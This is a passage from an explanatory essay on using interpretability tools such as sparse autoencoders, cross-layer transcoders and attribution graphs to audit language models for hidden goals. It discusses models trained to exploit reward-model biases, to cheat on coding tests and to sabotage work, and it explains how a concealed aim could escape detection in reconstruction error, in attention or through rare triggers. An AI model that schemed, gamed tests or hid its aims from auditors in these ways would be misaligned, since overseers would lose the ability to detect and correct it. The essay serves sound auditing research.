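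Since questioning had failed, the researchers used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. The SAE's training had not included the fictional documents. They examined the 20 features most active on the token before the Assistant's answer. One of these was also active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the documents about RM biases.

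This is encouraging, because an auditor could have a general-purpose SAE without knowing about the hidden goal. But in the original model, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up its examples would find several possible meanings and no mention of RM biases. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they could compare its activity with the list of biases they already had. An auditor might notice the same pattern by looking at where the feature is active in the model's odd answers, but nobody has tested this, since the researchers ran no auditing game.

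They also don't report suppressing the feature, so it may not cause any of the behaviour. It could, for example, respond to any unnecessary detail, which would include the populations and decimal places and perhaps the film recommendations. An attribution graph could show whether the feature contributes to the biased words.

### Blind tests with automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built auditing agents, language models that use tools to investigate another model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes one that can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

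AuditBench, the collection of 56 test models introduced earlier, allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. One version of the investigator could only chat with the model, while each of the others also had one of 12 tools. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each version 16 times on every model.

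AuditBench didn't include attribution graphs among its tools, so it doesn't show whether they would help. The closest substitute was an SAE, which gives an auditor features but doesn't show how they influence one another or the answer. Other internal tools included steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

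The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals and raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as openings for the model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because it produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, which misled the investigator.

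SAEs did help with one model, which criticised proposals to regulate AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. But the investigator succeeded more often with activation oracles, in 14 runs, and with two of the prompt-writing tools, in 15 runs each.

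An investigator can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE showed features related to input and output formats in programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and didn't discover the cheating. An attribution graph might help by connecting the features to a particular suspicious answer. It could also make the cheating harder to find, because the investigator would have to choose a token to trace and then interpret many more connections.

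Auditors can sometimes do well without tools for examining a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor who didn't know which were which classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations per model produced by an automated agent. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, so the test was easier than finding a hidden goal.

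### Nanda's doubts and the replies

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper, thinks the field has expected too much of tools that examine a model's internals. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, May 2025) criticises an argument he used to accept. The argument was that a capable deceptive AI could give its examiners whatever answers they wanted but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation, so interpretability is a realistic way to detect deception with high reliability. Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

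Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have serious flaws but thinks the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. Superposition and errors in the tools make it hard to be confident about a model's internals even if the model does nothing to hide them. Showing that deception is absent is also much harder than finding an example of it, because researchers can't easily tell whether they have missed something. He doubts that either approach will be highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people unless there are major breakthroughs. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences.

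His point about absence doesn't weaken the evidence about the hidden-objective model, where the researchers found something and tested it. It matters more when an audit finds nothing. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. Their method finds such goals 30 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7 percent. With a method that finds 90 percent of hidden goals, it would fall to about 1 percent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think their own method could easily miss an important computation, so a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" toward considering a model safe.

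One commenter on Nanda's post wrote that researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever might be deceptive. The answers were that existing explanations cover far less than that, even for tiny parts of a model, and that a feature can carry information its label doesn't mention, for example in its exact activation level. A model rebuilt from features that people believe they understand could therefore still contain the deception.

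Another reader argued that auditors don't need a complete account and only need to know whether the general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be an easier question, but auditors could answer it only if deception has some common internal sign that they can measure. The planted aim in the hidden-objective model had features that were active in nearly every conversation, but it isn't clear that an aim acquired in ordinary training would have them too.

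A third reply is that questioning may work better on test models than on real assistants, because companies put much more effort into making their assistants' answers look friendly than researchers put into test models. Internal evidence may hold up better than questioning on real assistants. The Llama replication fits this, because concealment training defeated the questioning but a relevant feature was still active. AuditBench gives less support, because on the models with the more robust of its two kinds of concealment training, investigators with internal tools did on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than investigators who could only chat.

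Nanda has since moved further from trying to fully understand a model. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team would give up ambitious reverse-engineering for methods it can test on concrete tasks with today's models. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple but work. But in the joint review, he and Lindsey agree that attribution graphs are useful for generating hypotheses.

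## How much of the computation stays unexplained

An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring if its graphs cover most of what the model computed. Several published figures are relevant, including an error of 21.7 percent, a match of 50 percent and a score of 0.61. These figures measure different things, and most come from Anthropic's 18-layer research model, not from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Reconstruction error

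Reconstruction error is the normalised difference between the original MLPs' outputs and the CLT's predictions of them. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7 percent for their largest Haiku CLT, which has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has an error of about 11.5 percent and 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. The error for Haiku is almost twice as large, although its CLT has three times as many features.

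A common way to normalise the gap is the fraction of variance unexplained. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for each layer as

(average of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (average of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

where y is the MLP's actual output, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average output over many tokens. A transcoder that always predicted the average would have an error of 100 percent. Because the formula compares squared lengths, the gap is larger than the percentage suggests. If Ameisen and colleagues normalised in a similar way, a typical error for Haiku is √0.217, or about 47 percent, as long as the variation that the CLT should reproduce.

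The error also varies widely between layers. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed the same number of active features in every layer, the error was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4 percent in the last layer. Features also tend to be most abstract in the middle layers. If a model represents an aim such as pleasing reward models mainly in these layers, a CLT is likely to miss more of it than the average error suggests.

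Lindsey and colleagues describe the size and training data of the hidden-objective model's CLT but do not report its reconstruction error. This CLT was smaller than Haiku's and was not trained on any conversations, so its error on the three biased answers was probably above 21.7 percent, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

Even an exact figure for the error wouldn't show how much of an answer a graph explains. A large error can be harmless if later layers don't use that part of the residual stream, and even a small error can contain the information that determined the next word.

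### Next-token match

The best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model has a next-token match of 50 percent, meaning that on half of the prompts, the replacement model running without error nodes has the same most likely next token as the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This makes the test harder, since even a fairly large error can leave a prediction made with 99 percent confidence unchanged. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, but the filter seems reasonable because an auditor has little interest in words that any model could predict.

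The replacement model can capture most of the original model's computation and still produce a different final word, because a mistake at any layer can change the output. It may also reach the same word through a different computation, so a match doesn't show that the explanation is right.

Match figures from different papers are hard to compare. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7 percent for an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. That study used different prompts and transcoders on a much smaller model, so its result doesn't show that researchers have nearly closed the gap. Comparisons also depend on whether each figure includes error nodes, because adding them back makes the match automatic.

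### Completeness and replacement

Attribution graphs include error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score and a completeness score to measure how much of the influence on an answer comes from these nodes. Both scores use the normalised edges and the influence matrix B, as in the invented graph.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error node:

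replacement = Σₑ B(output, e)

where e runs over the tokens of the prompt. In the invented graph, the only token has an influence of 0.525, so that is the replacement score.

Completeness gives partial credit. For each node that receives input, one takes the share of that input that comes from something other than an error node. One then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

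completeness = Σₙ Iₙ (1 − εₙ) / Σₙ Iₙ

where Iₙ is the influence of node n on the output and εₙ is the share of its input that comes from errors. Zhuo and colleagues confirm this weighting in their own account of the score.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
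| Sum | 2.1 | | 1.625 |

Completeness is therefore 1.625/2.1, or about 0.77. This counts the output itself with a weight of 1. Without it the result would be 0.75.

The same graph thus scores 0.77 by one measure and 0.525 by the other, and the difference comes from the length of the routes. The sum of the weights, 2.1, is also the average number of steps it takes to get back from the output to a token or an error. This gives

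1 − replacement = (average number of steps) × (1 − completeness)

or 0.475 = 2.1 × 0.226 in the invented graph. Completeness measures how much an average step loses to errors, and replacement measures the loss over the whole route.

The formula helps explain a published example in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the CLT. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness is nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement is only 0.37. The formula gives routes of about 2.0 steps with the CLT (0.39/0.20) and about 2.9 with the separate transcoders (0.63/0.22). The CLT loses about as much at each step but takes fewer steps, so its higher replacement score depends on skipping steps that the model may really take.

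Features explain less of the influence along a path as the path gets longer. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, features account for 64 percent of the influence after two steps and 41 percent after four. The path from the conversation's format to the extra verse has about four steps. An aim that works through several intermediate steps is therefore harder to trace to its origin than a fact the model simply recalls.

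### What pruning removes

These scores can describe either the full graph or the pruned graph that people read. For a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. They give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
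| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default threshold, nearly a third of the input to an average node comes from errors or nodes the reader can't see. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping the graph to 55 nodes, and a reader who wants to see more can raise the threshold.

Removing a single node can lower the scores much more if it lies on an important route. In the invented graph, most of the token's influence passes through F1, so pruning F1 and counting it as an error would lower completeness from 0.77 to 0.47 and replacement from 0.525 to 0.15. The real procedure avoids this by removing the least influential nodes first. But an aim that only slightly favours one word over another has little influence on that word, so its features may be among the first removed. In the soup example, the path from the RM-bias features to "Chocolate" was weak, but an auditor would probably still want to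 see it.

Lindsey and colleagues partly worked around this problem by marking key nodes by hand so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. This makes sense for presenting a result, but the published graphs may contain nodes that an auditor with no hypothesis would have lost. The researchers also merged the error nodes of all layers into one per token, so a reader can see where in the prompt an error lies but not in which layer.

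Researchers sometimes discard part of a graph before they prune it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs don't fit well in memory. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can also build the graph outwards from the answer, starting with the most influential nodes. They stop at a chosen number of nodes and count the unexplored ones as errors.

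### Losses that no score counts

Both scores count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. If researchers shuffled all the labels in the "telephone" graph, its scores would still be 0.80 and 0.61.

Feature labels lose a lot of detail even when they are roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues write that their interpretations of features are usually "much too coarse to account for their precise activation profiles". They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" lump together features with specialised roles at different depths. The lost detail could matter in an audit, because a feature labelled "flattery" might respond only to flattery of one particular company.

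The simplified diagrams leave out still more, because they show only a few boxes that researchers selected from a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams. They argue that a good diagram omits parts that are necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. This is reasonable, since a complete diagram would be unreadable, but it means someone has to judge which parts are boring enough to omit.

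One suggested remedy is to take a family of similar prompts and ignore any features that are active in all of them. For arithmetic, this would remove the features for maths in general and keep those for particular numbers. The method would be risky in a search for hidden goals, because it would remove the hidden-objective model's main RM-bias feature, which was active in 100 of 100 conversations.

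*ADAG* (2026) presents a pipeline that automates the grouping and labelling. The pipeline traces a set of prompts about state capitals, sorts the nodes into 64 groups and has a language model describe what activates each group and what the group promotes. It also scores the descriptions, so researchers can estimate how much information a label loses. People had already worked out the main steps of this test case by hand, so the result is easy to check, but it gives little evidence of how well the pipeline would describe an unfamiliar motive.

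Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is perhaps the most useful figure for an auditor, though they say it is difficult to quantify, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. Their published case studies all come from that quarter, and even there they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

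Tracing more prompts helps, but perhaps not much. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, an auditor who traced four suspicious answers would have a 68 percent chance of understanding at least one. The attempts probably aren't independent, though. If the CLT has no feature for the goal behind all four answers, all four graphs are likely to fail.

A failed search for a feature can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the CLT lacks features for some of the words, and they couldn't tell which. An auditor who found RM-bias features behind half of a model's odd answers would face the same problem.

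### A refusal with no visible origin

Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt for which error nodes hid the important part of the computation. A user disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its spelling and capitalization, but the model still refused. Features related to refusal were active just before its answer, so the graph showed the end of the explanation.

Almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model got from the odd spelling to recognizing a request it should refuse. Large errors are not surprising here, because the text was unlike most of the CLT's training data. The model evidently extracted something from the scrambled words that the CLT could not represent.

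The error figures for ordinary text are likely to be too low for strange prompts, which is a problem for an auditing tool. People who want to get around a model's safeguards often write such prompts, and so do auditors looking for hidden behaviour.

### Whether the error is random

If the error were random noise, it would make graphs less precise, but no motive could be hidden in it.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that removing error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. This shows that the errors matter, but it doesn't prove that they have structure, because any large enough change to the stream could disrupt a model. A fairer test would compare removing the error with adding a random change of the same length. If removing the error did more harm, that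 would be strong evidence that the error isn't just noise.

Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the error by about 11 percent on text kept out of training. A larger CLT can do better on new text only if the smaller one missed some regular pattern, so at least part of the error comes from patterns that a transcoder could learn. Ameisen and colleagues likewise attribute their own errors partly to having too few features to cover every concept the model might know.

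The refusal example also supports this, since the error there was concentrated on the words the model had to decipher. None of this shows what share of the error is structured. Some of it could be spread over so many tiny effects that no readable feature would ever capture it.

### Attempts to reduce it

Of the changes Ameisen and colleagues tried on the 18-layer model, replacing separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) improved the graph scores most. Adding features also helped, but by less each time.

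Researchers outside Anthropic have since had broadly similar results on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that leave about 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The resulting graphs have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

Zhuo and colleagues tried to make better use of a limited number of active features. TopK keeps only the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. The simple version keeps ten in each of Qwen's 36 layers, even though some layers are much harder to reproduce than others. Their Cross-Layer TopK instead keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. They compared both with JumpReLU, the function in Anthropic's CLTs, and with BatchTopK, which selects the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens in training and uses fixed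 thresholds afterwards.

| Method | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The new method did best on all three measures, but by small margins. It moved active features from the last nine layers to earlier ones, which lowered the error in most layers but raised it in the last nine. In the difficult layers 15 to 19, where the simple version had an error of more than 40 percent, it reduced the error by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

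Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a graph. In the table, JumpReLU has the largest error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence. The higher scores of Draye and colleagues do not establish that their CLTs are better, because Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts with an easy next word and studied a much larger model.

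Adding features alone looks like an inefficient way to reduce the error. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, the error fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer. If this trend continued, halving the error would take 2^(1/0.16), or about 76, times as many features. When they varied the number of active features, the exponent was −0.13, so halving the error would take about 200 times as many. That would be roughly 70,000 active features per token, too many for anyone to read the graph. These are long extrapolations, since the largest CLT in the first experiment had only four times as many features as the smallest.

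Draye and colleagues train CLTs to minimise reconstruction error, as a stand-in for the replacement score, which is closer to what researchers want. They tried training for a high replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Could a concealed aim lie in the error?

The way a CLT learns suggests which aims it is likely to miss. Suppose an aim adds a certain pattern to the MLP outputs on a fraction p of all tokens, and that the pattern has squared length s². A feature for this pattern would lower the average reconstruction loss by about p × s². It would also add about p × λ to the sparsity loss, because that penalty levels off near λ for each active feature. The net gain is roughly

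p (s² − λ)

If the pattern is weak, the gain is negative and the CLT does better without the feature, however common the aim is. A strong but rare pattern gives a small positive gain. A CLT has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them where they lower the loss most, which favors common patterns. This is a simplification, since several features can jointly represent a pattern, but it gives a reason to expect weak or rare motives to end up in the error.

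The amount of training data is another limit. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku CLT on about 16 billion tokens, so a pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 16 times. If a hidden goal is triggered only by a particular phrase, and that phrase never occurs in the data, the CLT cannot learn a feature for it.

The BatchTopK method may also keep the CLT from activating rare features when it should. It sets each feature's threshold to the average of its weakest surviving activations, taken only from batches in which the feature was active. Features tend to be active in bursts, so these batches show them at their strongest, and the threshold comes out too high. Zhuo and colleagues found that this bias is worst for rare features.

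They also treat a feature as dead if it hasn't been active for about 8 million tokens, and training then pushes it to reduce the remaining error. This is a sensible way to recover useless features, but a working feature for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would be treated as dead about two thirds of the time, and training might turn it into something else.

The aim in the hidden-objective model was easier to find because its main feature was active in every conversation tested and the CLT's training data included documents about the biases. Finding it is weak evidence that the method would find an aim that affects one conversation in a million, such as sabotaging code for only one customer.

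A hidden goal represented in the error still adds to the influence of the error nodes on prompts where it affects the answer. An auditor who sees a suspicious answer with unusually large errors should therefore count the case as unresolved. But errors are large anyway. In the "telephone" example, they account for 39 percent of the influence. If a hidden goal added influence equal to 5 percent of the existing total, their share would rise only to about 42 percent, a change nobody would notice.

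An auditor could test whether the error contributes to a behavior without interpreting the error. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw when a request mentions one customer but not when it mentions another. The auditor could run both versions of the prompt and replace the errors in one with those from the other. If the swap added or removed the flaw, the auditor would know that the cause was at least partly in the error, but not what the model was aiming for. The auditor would also need to have already caught the model inserting the flaw.

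## What a graph can miss or misstate even when its errors are small

Even if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every MLP output perfectly, its graph would leave out how the model computed its attention patterns and which features it kept inactive. The graph might also show a different computation from the one the model performed.

### What moved between tokens, and why

With attention patterns frozen, a graph can't show why information moved from one token to another, and on some prompts that is the only interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B. In the graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" leads to the output "B", as does a direct path from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that recognition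 affected which option the model attended to, and the attention patterns were frozen.

The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph had not pointed to them. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

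A graph could omit a motive in the same way. Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant to choose between a Norvik kettle and a cheaper rival, and it answers "Norvik". If a preference for Norvik works by directing attention to that name, the graph shows information about Norvik moving to the answer but doesn't show the preference. An assistant that attended to the name because Norvik's kettle had better reviews might produce much the same graph. An auditor could therefore overlook favouritism in the first assistant or wrongly see it in the second.

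Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs in July 2025 to explain some of this. For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score from the residual stream x at the token that receives information and the residual stream y at the token that supplies it:

score = xᵀ W y

where W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If features describe both streams, so that x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and y ≈ Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

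score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here a and b are the features' activations, and u and v are their patterns. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The full sum also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head, so the researchers sort the pairs by the size of their terms and read the largest.

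For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found a small group of heads that tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this explanation, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and activated them on A or C, and they report that the results supported it. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

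The same study includes a case where an ordinary graph would not have shown why the model gave opposite answers to two questions. The model says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to features on the word "banana", which vary slightly between the two prompts but not in a way that explains the different answers. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and activated a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. An ordinary graph adds up the contributions of all heads, so it can't show which ones were responsible.

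The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Someone with only the ordinary graph might well have used that plausible guess to explain what the graph left out.

### What attention attribution costs

Finding out which attention heads carry an edge requires separating the routes between its two features. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so there are 17¹⁰ routes across ten layers, or about two trillion, even before counting the different tokens it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

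This repair makes edges that pass through an MLP nonlinear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. The researchers also tried two methods that replace or decompose the attention layers instead. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

The method also explains scores, which are not quite the same as attention. Heads divide their attention among tokens in proportion to the exponential of each score. If three tokens have scores of 4, 0 and 0, the first gets about 96 percent of the attention. If the second token's score then rises to 4, the first gets only about half, although its own score is still 4. To explain why a model ignored one token, one may have to examine the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues have this information but no automatic way to pick out the relevant part.

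One of their experiments is also relevant to inhibition experiments in general. To stop the model from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all attention heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, others take over. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. Constrained patching always freezes attention, so it may overstate how much the unfrozen model depends on a feature.

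Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to remove most of its connections between tokens. On average, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90 percent of the attribution in a graph. Computing a graph that includes attention took several minutes instead of several hours. But retraining produces a different model, so an auditor could use this approach on a production assistant only if its developer released the sparse version, or if the auditor could show that the retraining had left any hidden goal in place.

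Researchers can also study heads without a graph. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across many texts. This is useful alongside a graph because a head that seems to check answers on one prompt may do something else on the next.

### Features that something has switched off

A graph contains only active features, so it leaves out any feature that others have suppressed completely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress the features that make the model decline to answer by default. If the model makes up a fact about someone, the graph shows the features that promoted that fact but not what kept the declining features inactive, which is also part of the explanation. A reader might then see deliberate deception when the cause was a name that resembled a familiar one.

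A real motive can disappear in this way too, if it suppresses another feature completely. Suppose the shopping assistant has a feature for mentioning a product's drawbacks, with a threshold of 1, and features for bad reviews add 3 to its input. If a feature for promoting Norvik contributes −1.5, the total is 1.5, so the drawbacks feature is active and the graph shows the negative edge between the two. If the contribution is −2.5, the total is 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the drawbacks feature vanishes from the graph along with every edge into it. If the Norvik feature has no other effect, the graph then assigns it zero influence on the answer, and pruning removes it as well.

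Researchers who suspect that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand and calculate its incoming edges. But tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so it is hard to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues narrow the search by comparing pairs of prompts, such as the ones about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and looking only at features that are active on at least one prompt of the pair.

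An auditor could similarly give the assistant the same bad reviews twice, once under Norvik's name and once under a rival's. The drawbacks feature would be active only for the rival. The auditor could then add that feature to the Norvik graph and find the edge of −2.5.

Comparing two prompts works only if they differ in whatever triggers the motive. An auditor who varied the price of the kettle would find the drawbacks feature inactive both times and learn nothing. If 20 properties of a prompt might matter, testing each takes at least 20 comparisons, and testing every pair takes another 190. The auditor therefore needs a hypothesis before starting, which gives up some of the advantage graphs are supposed to have over simpler tools.

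Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching without one by removing active features and seeing which inactive features become active. In the example, removing the Norvik feature would raise the input of the drawbacks feature from 0.5 to 3. But if two features each contributed −2.5, removing either one alone would bring the input only to 0.5, and the search would miss both.

It might seem easier to look at the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on a prompt. Most of these weights are meaningless, however. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection to one another, including pairs that are never active together. To filter out such pairs, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight V from feature s to feature t by a measure of how often the two are active together:

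adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

If feature s always switches feature t off, the two are never active on the same token, so the adjusted weight between them is zero. The filter therefore removes the most effective suppressors along with the noise. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues still list finding important suppressive edges as an open question.

### A shorter route to the same output

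A CLT learns to match the model's MLP outputs, but it may compute them in a different way than the model does. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which the replacement model responds to disturbances as the original does.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a tiny network that the researchers wired by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), that is, whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true.

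Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
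| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network needs both steps, because the neuron in the second layer reads only the results of the first. The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and four of them each recognised one of the four inputs whose answer is true.

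For the input in the first row of the table, a single feature writes both the first layer's results and the final answer. A graph would show a path from the inputs through this feature to the answer, but it would not show that the answer depends on e and g.

### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

The sparsity loss counts active features and adds very little for additional decoder vectors. If a feature with one decoder vector has a value of 3 inside the tanh function, its penalty is tanh(3), or 0.995, so two such features in different layers have a total penalty of 1.990. A single feature that writes to both layers has a joined decoder vector √2 times as long, and its penalty is tanh(4.24), or just under 1. If both options reproduce the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature, whether or not the model takes an intermediate step between the two layers.

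A lookup table normally needs more features in total, which should limit the problem. If the toy network checked ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it could use 21 neurons, while the table would need 1,024 features, one for each of the 2¹⁰ true cases. Language models deal with far more combinations, so a CLT can't replace all of their reasoning with lookup. The shortcut seems most likely for narrow behaviour that takes only a few forms in the CLT's training data.

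An inhibition experiment may not reveal the shortcut. If researchers suppress the lookup feature's output in the first layer of the toy network, e and g fall to zero, and the second layer then sets i to zero as well. The answer disappears, as the graph predicted. This confirms that the feature matters, but not that the graph shows the right path. Researchers would have to disturb e alone to expose the error. The real network's answer would then change, while the CLT would still write i directly from the lookup feature.

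### How a shortcut could hide or invent an aim

To distinguish a hidden goal from a set of habits, a graph has to show the intermediate step that different answers share. Suppose a recipe request leads a model to represent "what reward models prefer", and that representation leads it to add chocolate. A CLT that skips the middle step would show a direct link from recipes to chocolate. If it also skipped that step for poems and law schools, one goal would appear as three separate habits.

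This didn't happen with the extra verse or the 9-1-1 reminder, because the hidden-objective model's graphs contain RM-bias features for both. It may have partly happened with the soup. The direct link from cooking to "Chocolate" may well come from training, as Lindsey and colleagues think, but a shortcut in the CLT would look the same. A graph of the soup prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer would help check for such a shortcut, because it couldn't skip steps this way.

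A transcoder can also learn a feature for something that the model doesn't compute as a unit. Olah (2025) gives an example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to treat as preliminary. A network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. In the transcoder's training data, 5 percent of the examples are the same input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learns the expected features plus an extra one that detects this repeated input and produces the whole output for it. The extra feature reduces activity because it replaces three others, but nothing in the original network corresponds to it.

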